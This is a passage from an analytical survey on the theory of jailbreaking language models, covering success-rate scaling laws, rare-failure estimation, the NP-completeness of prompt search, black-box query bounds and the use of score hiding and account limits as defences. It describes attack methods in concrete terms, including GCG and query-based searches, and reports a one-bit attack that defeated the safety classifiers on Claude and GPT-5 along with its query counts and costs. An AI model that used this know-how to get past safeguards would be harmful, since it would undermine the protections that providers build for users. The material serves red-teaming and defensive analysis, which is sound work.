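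The three formulas can agree at small budgets and still differ widely at larger ones. In the table below, all three leave 37% of requests unbroken after 100 tries. The drifting column uses the values Biroli fitted to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (*m* = 4.40, *s* = 1.76), and the fixed exponent of 0.5 matches that column's slope at 100 tries. The last column adds Halder and colleagues' exponential factor with μ = 0.001.

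| Tries per request | Fixed exponent | Drifting exponent | Fixed exponent with exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.0002% |

### Is the crossover an artefact?

Biroli attributes the exponential crossover to the size of the test sets. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. After enough tries, it is nearly the only one that hasn't succeeded, so the failure rate falls exponentially, as it would for a single request. The same happens in the two-group example beyond 10,000 tries, because no request in it has less than a 0.01% chance of succeeding per try.

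If this is right, adding requests should delay the crossover, because a longer list usually contains a harder request. Biroli checked this by taking random subsets of the 400 requests, and the smaller subsets did switch to exponential decay sooner.

Both explanations roughly predict the contrast that Halder and colleagues found between plain and attacked requests. A suffix that raises every density tenfold also lets the hardest request succeed in a tenth as many attempts, so a crossover that lay beyond the sampling budget could now fall within it. Strong models would show the crossover later than weak ones for the same reason. Telling the explanations apart would require repeating the experiment with many more requests to see whether the crossover moves. Biroli did not do this, and says the barrier model does not cover iterative attacks such as GCG.

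Biroli's evidence is also limited because most of the experiments added random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the language model, which a user with only a chat window cannot do. A check that used typographical changes instead covered one language model and 100 requests. It supported the form of Biroli's mathematical model but gave different parameter values.

The main judge was also very lenient. In a blind check of 500 replies from the smaller Qwen model, people agreed with only 14% of this judge's positive verdicts, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. The five-parameter model still forecast better than the Beta method under the stricter judge, so the drift in the exponent doesn't seem to depend on the lenient one. The densities do depend on it, so they shouldn't be read as rates of real harm.

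For a defender, the spread of densities matters as well as the average. Biroli's formula implies that, for the same average barrier, a small attack succeeds on more requests when the barriers vary widely, but a very large attack succeeds on fewer. A developer who cares about a few catastrophic requests would want the high barriers on those requests, but none of these curves can show whether they are there, because the curves count all requests equally.

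### Estimating failures too rare to see

One can try to estimate the probability of rare failures from a sample too small to rely on observing them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst of *n* randomly drawn prompts will be. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each prompt in a small test, then extrapolate from the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the negative logarithm of the probability exceeded by only 1/*n* of prompts should fall as a power of *n*.

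For example, suppose that each prompt in the top 1% has at least a one in a million chance of working, and each prompt in the top 0.1% has at least a one in a thousand chance. The negative natural logarithm of this minimum probability halves between the two groups, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, the minimum probability is 3% for the top 0.01% and 18% for the top 0.001%. A test that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would probably find no failures, yet the best of 100,000 prompts would work about one time in six.

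Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested the method on Claude models. When they forecast from a sample of 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of any harmful reply, because measuring one sentence takes a single pass through the network. The researchers also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

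Estimating the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful reply can take thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less, sample replies from this altered version, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely it is under the original model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies from the altered model are harmful, and that each was 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, and it works well only if the altered model often writes the same kinds of harmful reply as the original. Otherwise, a small sample will probably miss those replies and the estimate will be too low.

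Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of an event without ever seeing it. They fed random tokens to tiny models of one, two and four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the most likely next one. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and used about 4 billion samples to establish the true rates. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

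One of their methods splits the model's final activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Another method searches for inputs that produce the token and uses importance sampling to correct for the search. The search methods did better overall, but they fail when successful inputs are hard to find, which is the case a defender would most like to measure.

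Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed that search methods often return an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. They also found that the method of pairing parts tends to overestimate, because the parts are not really independent. Their alternative breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. This method was often more accurate than pairing when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but it could do worse when the scoring penalized underestimates much more. Parulekar and Liu also used small models, and predicting one token is much simpler than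 judging a whole reply, so none of this work yet gives a usable density for a commercial model.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts for one request, submits each once, and sees no success. If the density were 0.03%, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the density is below 0.03%. In general, *n* tries without a success give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*.

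Under that limit, an attacker who makes as many tries as the developer could still be likely to succeed. If the density were 0.03%, another 10,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the developer would need about 3 million tries without a success.

The limit is weaker still when a test spreads its tries over many requests. With 100 tries on each of 100 requests, the 0.03% limit applies only to the average success rate across requests, and the limit for any single request is 3%. Both limits double if the judge misses half of the real successes.

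A test that finds no adversarial prompts also gives almost no information about how far below the limit their density lies. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample with no successes cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. An attacker with a large budget might find a prompt at the first probability but could not at the second. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key in one try is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. No feasible amount of sampling could show that a model's density is that low, so such a claim would need a proof.

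Even a proof about density would apply only to one way of drawing prompts, and only to attackers who don't learn from earlier tries. Angell and colleagues estimated that ordinary rewording raised one of Phi-4's failure rates about 200,000-fold. An attack that does learn from earlier tries can also succeed in far fewer than 1/ρ tries, as in the smooth hill example.

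## Worst-case complexity of finding a prompt

Random sampling uses only the model's replies to prompts. Someone with the weights could instead try to work out from them which prompts succeed. The NP-completeness theorem of Yu and colleagues implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can do this for every model.

### Checking a prompt is fast

In their version of the problem, the input is a transformer, a list of queries with the wanted answers, a limit on the loss and a limit on the prompt's length. The question is whether some prompt within the length limit, placed in front of every query, keeps the average loss on the answers within the loss limit. With a single query and a loss limit of log 2, a prompt succeeds if the model gives exactly the wanted answer with at least 50% probability.

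The problem is in NP because one pass through the network can compute the loss on a target answer, and the limit on the prompt's length keeps that pass short.

Checking a prompt is harder if any harmful reply counts as a success. An attacker might want a prompt that produces a harmful reply more than 50% of the time, and there can be far too many harmful replies to add up their probabilities one by one. A checker can instead sample 1,000 replies and judge each one. This is easily enough to distinguish 40% from 60%, but not 49.9% from 50.1%. The problem of finding such a prompt therefore stays close to NP only if the checker may use random samples and ignore borderline cases.

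A program that quickly answered the yes-or-no question could also find the prompt. If a successful prompt of 20 tokens exists, it can be written as 332 bits and found one bit at a time. The first question is whether any successful prompt starts with a 0. If none does, the first bit must be a 1. The second question is whether any successful prompt starts with that first bit followed by a 0, and the search continues this way until 332 questions have determined the whole prompt. Each question is in NP, so the same program can answer it after a suitable translation.

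### A model that checks a formula

The harder half of the theorem uses 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses that each join three variables, or their negations, with "or". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes every clause true. For example, take three variables *a*, *b* and *c* and four clauses:

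1. *a* or *b* or *c*
2. not *a* or *b* or *c*
3. *a* or not *b* or *c*
4. not *a* or not *b* or not *c*

Each clause excludes one of the eight possible assignments. The second excludes the one in which only *a* is true. Four assignments satisfy the whole formula, including the one in which *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false.

Yu and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a transformer that gives a specific answer only if the prompt encodes a satisfying assignment. Their inequalities assume at least six variables and six clauses, so the small formula here only illustrates the method.

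The transformer's vocabulary has a token for each variable (A, B and C), a token for each clause (K1 to K4) and a stop token. The query is K1. The wanted answer, which plays the part of the harmful reply, is K2, K3, K4 and then stop. The model works as follows:

- An attention layer averages over the text, which gives the share of the text that each token makes up.
- The next layer reads these shares as truth values. With three variables and four clauses, a variable counts as true if its token makes up more than a third of the text, and as false if the token is absent.
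- When the text ends in K1, the model checks clause 1. If the clause is true, the next token of the wanted answer, K2, gets a high score. If it is false, K2 scores below zero, while A, B, C and K1 always score exactly zero. The model checks clause 2 when the text ends in K2, and so on.
- A large penalty stops the model from skipping ahead to a later clause token.

Now compare two prompts. One has 12 copies of A and 12 of C, and the other has 12 copies of A alone.

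| Text ends in | Clause checked | Prompt with A and C | Prompt with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | *a* or *b* or *c* | true, model gives K2 | true, model gives K2 |
| K2 | not *a* or *b* or *c* | true, model gives K3 | false, K3 has a probability below 2% |
| K3 | *a* or not *b* or *c* | true, model gives K4 | |
| K4 | not *a* or not *b* or not *c* | true, model stops | |

The model gives the wanted answer more than 99% of the time when the prompt contains both A and C, but less than 2% of the time with A alone, well below the 50% threshold. The prompt contains many copies of A because clause tokens accumulate in the text as the model writes, and a single copy would soon make up too small a share.

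Conversely, a satisfying assignment can be read off any successful prompt, whatever else the prompt contains, so a fast program for finding prompts would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The exceptions are the assignments in which every variable is true or every variable is false, which no prompt can represent, just as three tokens can't each make up more than a third of a text. The proof checks these two assignments directly in the formula. The published weights also need two small corrections, one to weight the average evenly and one to avoid penalizing the token that is due, but the theorem still holds with both.

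The construction uses only one query and one answer, so finding a prompt is hard even when it doesn't have to work for many requests, as a universal jailbreak must. Yu and colleagues prove the same result for models that always pick the most likely token, so the difficulty doesn't depend on randomness. One working attention layer is enough for the result to hold. But the vocabulary in the proof grows with the formula, while a commercial model's vocabulary has a fixed size.

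### Related theorems and their conditions

Researchers proved similar results for neural networks before chat assistants existed. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that, for networks built from ReLU units, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The inputs to these networks are lists of real numbers, such as sensor readings, rather than tokens.

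When each unit in a network either passes its input on or returns zero, the difficulty of finding a suitable input comes from the number of possible on-off patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find a suitable input that produces the pattern or show that there is none. A pattern that works is therefore a short proof that a suitable input exists, but a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

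Without a limit on length, the problem can be much harder than NP. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether a transformer that only accepts or rejects its input accepts any input. If the input can have any length and the arithmetic is exact, this problem is undecidable, meaning no program answers it correctly for every such transformer. Roughly, this is because an input can encode a computation of any length, and the transformer can check each step. With fixed-width numbers, as on real hardware, they found decidable cases that are still NEXPTIME-hard. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long.

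| Problem | Permitted inputs | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a ReLU network | Real numbers within linear limits | NP-complete |
| Finding a prompt | Token strings of polynomial length | NP-complete |
| Transformer satisfiability, exact arithmetic | Token strings of any length | Undecidable |
| Transformer satisfiability, fixed-width arithmetic | Token strings of any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard in some cases |

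Undecidability can't apply to a released model with a limited context window, because its prompts are finite in number.

### Finding one prompt and ruling out all of them

One successful prompt proves that a model is breakable, but proving that a model is secure means showing that every permitted prompt fails, and there may be no comparably short proof of that. Complexity theorists place the question "Is this model secure?" in the class coNP, where "no" answers have short proofs. In the class NP, "yes" answers do. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If the two classes differ, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs can cover every secure model.

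Worst-case hardness therefore burdens the defender more than the attacker. An attacker can give up on a hard model and try another, or look for a different request that works. A developer who wants a certificate needs an answer that covers all prompts for the particular model they plan to sell.

The developer chooses the model, however. A program that refuses everything is trivial to certify, and more useful systems might also have a structure that makes proofs short. Katz and colleagues' solver proved some safety properties of 300-unit networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions, because it could rule out large groups of on-off patterns at once. A language model has far more units, and "harmful" is much harder to specify than a limit on a steering command.

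Lin and colleagues build the asymmetry into their definition of a jailbreak oracle, a procedure that searches for harmful replies to a given prompt. It returns Sat with a harmful reply, Unsat with evidence of how thoroughly it searched, or a provisional Timeout if time runs out first. The names come from solvers for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. A complete SAT solver returns Unsat only after ruling out every assignment, whereas the oracle's Unsat covers only the search it carried out.

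Even an exhaustive Unsat result from this oracle would rule out sufficiently likely harmful replies to only one prompt, which is far from certifying the whole model.

The search for replies can be hard by itself, depending on how likely a reply must be to count. With a fixed threshold of one in a million, at most a million replies could qualify, since probabilities add up to 1. A program could find them all by extending partial replies and dropping any whose probability fell below the threshold. But nearly every long reply has a tiny probability, so a fixed threshold would exclude most of the realistic answers. Lin and colleagues make the threshold proportional to the typical probability of a text of the same length, so the number of candidates can grow exponentially with length. Their system samples replies at random and then explores the most promising partial replies, using a judge that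 gives scores instead of a yes or no.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, the worst-case time for an NP-complete problem is not polynomial, but it could grow like 2ⁿ or much more slowly. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a more exact bound, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, states that with long enough clauses, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

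Theorists used ETH to estimate the difficulty of many other problems, usually by translating 3-SAT into them. As Bill Gasarch explains in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the exponential lower bound carries over if the translation makes the instance only proportionally larger. In the translation of Yu and colleagues, the number of weights in the model grows faster, roughly with the square of the formula's size. ETH would still have implied that the worst-case time for finding a prompt grows exponentially with the square root of the number of weights.

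On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, the new algorithm takes about 2ᴱ steps, with *E* proportional to

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of *n*, which is what ETH ruled out. Since SETH implies ETH, SETH is false too. OpenAI included a proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, of a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was a simpler proof by late November.

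The results that relied on ETH or SETH have now lost their support. Fortnow lists several:

- Under ETH, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of *n* points takes time exponential in *n*.
- Under ETH, when the group has a fixed size *k*, the obvious method of about *n*ᵏ steps is close to the best possible.
- Under SETH, finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of *n* takes close to *n*² steps.

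The square-root bound for prompt search is one of the bounds that depended on ETH. These bounds may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they need new arguments. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the weaker assumption that, for some *c* between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power *n*ᶜ steps. Prompt search is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on ETH. P versus NP remains open, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

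The new algorithm has no practical use. If we set the unknown constant in *E* to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 1.05*n* for 1,000 variables, which is no better than trying every assignment. It falls to 0.66*n* at 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with OpenAI's parameters, the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical SAT solvers use.

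Still, the episode shows the risk of basing security on a belief that a problem is hard. ETH had stood for 27 years. Gasarch notes that two other popular hardness conjectures were refuted at about the same time, although by tiny margins. One concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, where the exponent in the best known running time fell from 2 to 1.9992. A defence that relied on the exact conjecture would have lost its security proof, even though attacks on it had hardly become faster.

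### Why a faster SAT algorithm barely affects prompt search

To use a SAT algorithm on a language model, an attacker would translate the model and the test for success into a circuit of *s* logic gates, with the bits of the prompt as its input. The standard method for converting a circuit into a formula gives each gate its own variable and adds a few clauses that tie the gate's output to its inputs. The resulting formula has about *s* variables and is satisfiable exactly when a successful prompt exists.

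For a prompt of 20 tokens, only 332 of these variables are free. Once the attacker sets them, running the circuit determines the rest. An algorithm whose running time depends on the total number of variables does not exploit this.

Suppose that running the model takes 10 billion operations, and count each as a single gate, though a real multiplication needs many more. Trying all 2³³² prompts takes about 2³⁶⁵ operations. With *s* = 10¹⁰ and the constant again set to 1, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is

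10¹⁰ × 5.05 / 5.76 ≈ 8.8 billion.

So the guarantee is about 2 to the power 8.8 billion, compared with 2³⁶⁵ for blind search. A larger model widens the gap, because *s* grows while the prompt stays at 332 bits. To match blind search here, the exponent would have to fall to about the fourth root of *s*.

A bound of the form 2ᵒ⁽ˢ⁾ guarantees only that the exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of *s* as *s* grows. For this model, an exponent of one millionth of *s* would still be 10,000, far more than 332. Fortnow makes a similar point about other NP problems. For example, the new algorithm does not improve on existing ones for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Faster algorithms for all of NP would require an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, and OpenAI's result is far from that.

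### Why the theorem protects no particular model

If P and NP differ, NP-completeness guarantees that hard instances exist, but a developer can't infer from it whether its own model is one of them. Many 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve. Half of all assignments satisfy the four-clause formula above, so someone guessing at random would need two tries on average. Solvers also handle many large formulas from industry by exploiting their structure.

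The models in the proof are also very different from commercial ones. Yu and colleagues construct a transformer that checks a logical formula. If the formula has only one solution, the model's output doesn't usefully indicate whether a prompt is close to working. Developers train chat models on examples of refusals, and nothing in that process builds in a hard formula. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could be enough to get past Phi-4's refusals.

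An attacker can also settle for less than the best prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, but they note that this doesn't extend to the gradient-based methods used in practice, which usually stop at a local optimum. Finding a prompt that meets a fixed threshold is also NP-hard in the worst case. But GCG has often met the attacker's threshold on real models, and a worst-case theorem would still hold even if GCG did so on every model released so far.

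A developer who wanted to rely on computational hardness for protection would need a way to produce instances that are hard on average, as cryptographers do when they generate keys. Fortnow asks what an efficient algorithm for all of NP would let people do that they can't already do by other means, and the only example he names is breaking codes.

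## How many queries a black-box attacker needs

The NP-completeness theorem for prompt search concerns an attacker who can read the model's weights. Most attackers of commercial services can only submit prompts and read the responses. In this black-box setting, theorists can prove lower bounds on the number of queries without assuming that P and NP differ, because they don't count computing time.

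Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener devised the standard framework, which Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, surveys. The attacker knows that the target's scoring function *f* belongs to some class of functions, but not which member of the class it is. The black-box complexity of the class is

min over algorithms *A* of (max over functions *f* of E[*T*(*A*, *f*)]),

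where *T* is the number of queries up to and including the first optimal prompt, and E is the average over the algorithm's random choices. In words, it is the average number of queries that the best algorithm makes on whichever function is worst for it.

Black-box complexity counts only queries, not the computation between them, so an NP-hard problem can have a low black-box complexity. Doerr's example is finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. With 100 points, a searcher can ask about each of the 4,950 pairs, work out the answer offline, and submit it as query 4,951. An attack that needs few queries may therefore still need a lot of computation, but more computation can't reduce the minimum number of queries.

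### No free lunch

Suppose there are only three prompts, A, B and C, and each either works or fails. That gives eight possible models. If all eight are equally likely, A works on half of them. Whether A works or fails, four models remain possible, and B and C each work on two of them, so no order of trying the prompts is better than any other.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the general version, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) summarises it, all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible scoring functions. The theorem counts only algorithms that never repeat a query. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the result to hold over a smaller set of functions. The functions must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under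 permutation, which means that shuffling any function's scores among the prompts always gives another function in the set.

Structured problems do not meet this condition. Suppose that A and B are near-copies that always give the same result. Only four of the eight models remain. They include the model in which only C works but not the one in which only A works, so the set is no longer closed under permutation. If A fails, B always fails too, while C still works half the time. An attacker who tries A and then C now does better than one who tries A and then B.

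Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation, and *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives a property of neighbouring candidates that lets local search beat blind search. The scores that prompts get from a language model are far from randomly shuffled, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't protect developers. It implies only that an attacker has to exploit something about how models behave.

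### One marked prompt among N

The hardest case is a search in which one prompt out of *N* works and each reply is only a yes or a no, so a wrong guess rules out only one candidate. If the successful prompt is placed at random, it is equally likely to be at any position in whatever order the attacker chooses, so the attacker needs (*N* + 1)/2 queries on average. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that no algorithm does better. For strings of *n* bits, the average is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.5 queries, and *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that no hill-climbing or evolutionary method can be faster.

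If *K* of the *N* candidate prompts work instead of one, the average number of queries falls to (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1), so the attacker needs many queries only if successful prompts are extremely rare.

### How feedback changes the cost

Suppose exactly one 20-token suffix works, and each position has 100,000 possible tokens. If the attacker learns from each reply only whether the whole suffix is right, they need about 10¹⁰⁰/2 queries on average.

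Now suppose the reply reveals how many of the 20 tokens are right. The attacker can then work through the positions one at a time, as on the smooth hill, using at most 100,000 queries per position, or 2 million in all.

With a shortlist of 256 tokens for each of the 20 positions, the maximum falls to 20 × 256 = 5,120 queries. GCG uses the model's derivatives to make such shortlists. The search works only if the right token for every position is on its shortlist. If each has an independent 90% chance of being there, all 20 are there only 12% of the time.

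A cleverer attacker can do better still. A score that counts the right tokens is the rule of the board game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden row of colours. Martinsson and Su (2020), in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*, worked out how the number of guesses grows for any number of colours *k* and positions *n*. They also quote an explicit upper bound from earlier work by Jäger and Peczarski:

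*n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − *n* + *k* + 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For *n* = 20 and *k* = 100,000 it comes to 100,081.

The attacker needs fewer guesses because each one tests every position at once. A guess that repeats one token 20 times reveals how often that token occurs in the hidden suffix. About 100,000 such guesses identify all the tokens, and roughly 100 more locate them by repeatedly halving the set of possible positions. The attacker can't use far fewer than 100,000 guesses, because each guess tests only one token per position.

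| What the reply reveals | Method | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole suffix is right | Any order | about 5 × 10⁹⁹ on average |
| Number of right tokens | One position at a time | at most 2 million |
| Number of right tokens | All positions at once | at most 100,081 |
| Number of right tokens, with shortlists of 256 | One position at a time | at most 5,120 |
| Number of right tokens, with shortlists of 256 | All positions at once | at most 337 |

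A search can take few queries even when the replies are only yes or no. If each reply revealed whether the guess came before or after the hidden suffix in dictionary order, the attacker could halve the candidates every time and find the right one among 10¹⁰⁰ in about 333 queries. Doerr gives a lower bound of about log_*k*(*N*) queries when each reply has *k* possible values, because the replies must carry enough information to single out one of *N* candidates. For yes-or-no replies and 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, the bound is 332, so halving is close to the minimum. When the reply reveals only whether the whole suffix is right, the answer is almost certain to be no, so the first reply carries only about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁸ bits.

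In a real model, the effect of one token on the loss depends on the other tokens, and many different suffixes may work, so the loss is not a count of correct tokens. But experiments on real systems also show that the number of queries needed rises steeply as feedback becomes less informative.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made tiny changes to photographs until an image classifier gave a wrong label of their choosing. The median attack took 11,550 queries when they could see the probability of every label, 49,624 when they could see only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when they could see the top label alone. Across these three settings, their success rate fell only from 99% to 90%.

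Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) report in *Bits Leaked per Query* that attacks on language models took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the reply, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was visible. They tested seven models on jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack. They also estimated *I*, the average number of bits a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeds. Doubling *I* roughly halved the number of queries for attacks that learned from earlier replies. Attacks that only kept rewording the request gained much less. For jailbreaks, the judge counted any reply that a moderation service flagged as harmful, which is a looser test than checking whether the reply answers the request.

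The theory in *Bits Leaked per Query* is weaker than the measurements. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who tolerates a failure probability of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/*I* queries, where *I* is the number of bits leaked per query. This bound can fail when a single reply answers a yes-or-no question with certainty. In that case *I* can be one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of ten for ε = 0.1%. The printed proof omits a term that would have prevented this error.

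### Finding a local optimum

An attacker who keeps making small improvements eventually reaches a local optimum, a prompt that no neighbouring prompt beats. Theorists have studied how many queries it takes to reach a local optimum on the *n*-dimensional cube. Its points are the strings of *n* bits, and two points are neighbours if they differ in one bit.

David Aldous proved in 1983 that some landscapes on the cube require about 2ⁿᐟ² queries, even from algorithms that make random choices. Aaronson's *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments* explains the construction. A random walk starts at a random point and flips one random bit at each step. The height of a point is when the walk first reaches it, and the searcher wants the lowest point. Every point except the start has a lower neighbour, the one the walk arrived from, so the start is the only local optimum. But after a few thousand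 steps on a cube of 332 dimensions, the walk's position is almost independent of where it began, so a searcher who finds a point of height one million has learned almost nothing about where to go next.

Aaronson gave a simpler proof of a slightly stronger bound, and Zhang's *New upper and lower bounds for randomized and quantum Local Search* established the exact rate of growth, 2ⁿᐟ²√*n*. A simple algorithm achieves this rate by sampling roughly 2ⁿᐟ² random points, picking the lowest and walking downhill from it. Only about 2ⁿᐟ² points are likely to be lower than that starting point, which limits the length of the descent.

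For a 20-token suffix written as 332 bits, 2ⁿᐟ² is about 10⁵⁰, whereas searching the smooth hill took at most about 900 tries. Aldous's landscape has a single lowest point, just as the smooth hill has a single summit, so having no false summits is not enough to make a search easy.

These bounds apply to searchers who can only query the score. For searchers who also know how to compute it, David Johnson, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988. In a PLS problem, the task is to find any local optimum, and an algorithm can compute the score and neighbours of any candidate in polynomial time. A local optimum always exists, because the best candidate overall is one.

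Some problems are PLS-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in PLS. Zhang mentions an example on the cube. Its input is a list of weighted clauses, each joining two variables with "or". The score is the total weight of the true clauses, and a move flips one variable. Reducing a model's loss by changing one token at a time also fits the definition of PLS. This doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since PLS contains easy problems too.

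In any case, the attacker doesn't need a local optimum. Any prompt past the judge's threshold will do, and finding one may be far easier or far harder:

- In Aldous's landscape, if the lowest 0.1% of points count as successes, random sampling finds one in about 1,000 queries, while the local optimum takes about 10⁵⁰.
- On the combination lock with 100 dials, nearly every wrong combination is a local optimum, because its 900 neighbours are all equally wrong. Finding a local optimum and checking it takes 901 queries, while opening the lock takes about 5 × 10⁹⁹.

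So the lower bound for the cube doesn't transfer to prompt search in either direction. The bound also depends on exponentially long downhill paths, and Aaronson admits he has no good answer for why such paths almost never occur in practical problems. Researchers would have to measure how rugged the landscapes of real models are.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A provider can decide how much of its model's loss landscape outsiders see, even though it can't easily change the landscape itself. Suppose a change to a prompt doubles the probability of a compliant opening from one in a billion to two in a billion. An attacker who sees the loss can detect this with one query for each version of the prompt. An attacker who sees only replies would need about half a billion tries with the better prompt, on average, to see one success. Hiding the loss therefore makes the most difference early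 in a search, when every candidate prompt is still failing.

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo output exact harmful strings, using the model's token probabilities as scores to guide the search. They succeeded on 79.6% of 574 strings when spending at most 10 cents per string, and on 86% when spending at most 20 cents. The starting prompt also mattered. The one they chose worked without any search for 28% of the strings, but when they started from random tokens, they succeeded on only 2 of the 20 strings they tried.

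OpenAI restricted access to these probabilities in September 2023 and again in March 2024. According to Hayase and colleagues, an attacker could still reconstruct them in May 2024, but at a much higher price. They also attacked OpenAI's free moderation service, which returned scores along with its verdicts. After 2,000 requests of 32 texts each, they found one suffix that got 99.2% of unseen harmful strings past the service.

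An attacker who sees no scores needs even more queries, but the search is still feasible. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only one bit per query, whether the system flagged the exchange. It defeated the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 660,000 queries costing $330, and GPT-5's input classifier with 800,000 queries costing $210. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, spent months developing the attack and ran it on accounts that the providers had exempted from bans. They write that the repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. They recommend that providers look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as checking individual exchanges.

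Money is no obstacle at these prices, so limits on accounts provide most of the protection. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged and the provider closed each account after 50 flags, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the search would take almost two years on a single account, but only about a day if one prompt in a thousand worked. Limits also restrict honest customers, and an attacker with ten accounts can send ten times as many queries.

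### Searching on a copy

The black-box bounds all assume that the attacker doesn't know which function the target computes. Doerr points out that the black-box complexity of a single known function is one query, because the best algorithm submits the answer immediately. An attacker with a copy of the model can search offline, without query limits or bans, and send only the resulting prompt to the real service.

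Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, show how a query bound depends on what the attacker doesn't know. They study classifiers that an attacker fools by changing inputs slightly. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training method, but doesn't know the training data. An attack counts as a success if it causes at least half as many errors as the best possible attack. Suppose that any one fixed attack succeeds against at most a share *s* of the classifiers that training could have produced. To succeed with 99% probability, the attacker then needs at least

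log₂(0.99/*s*)

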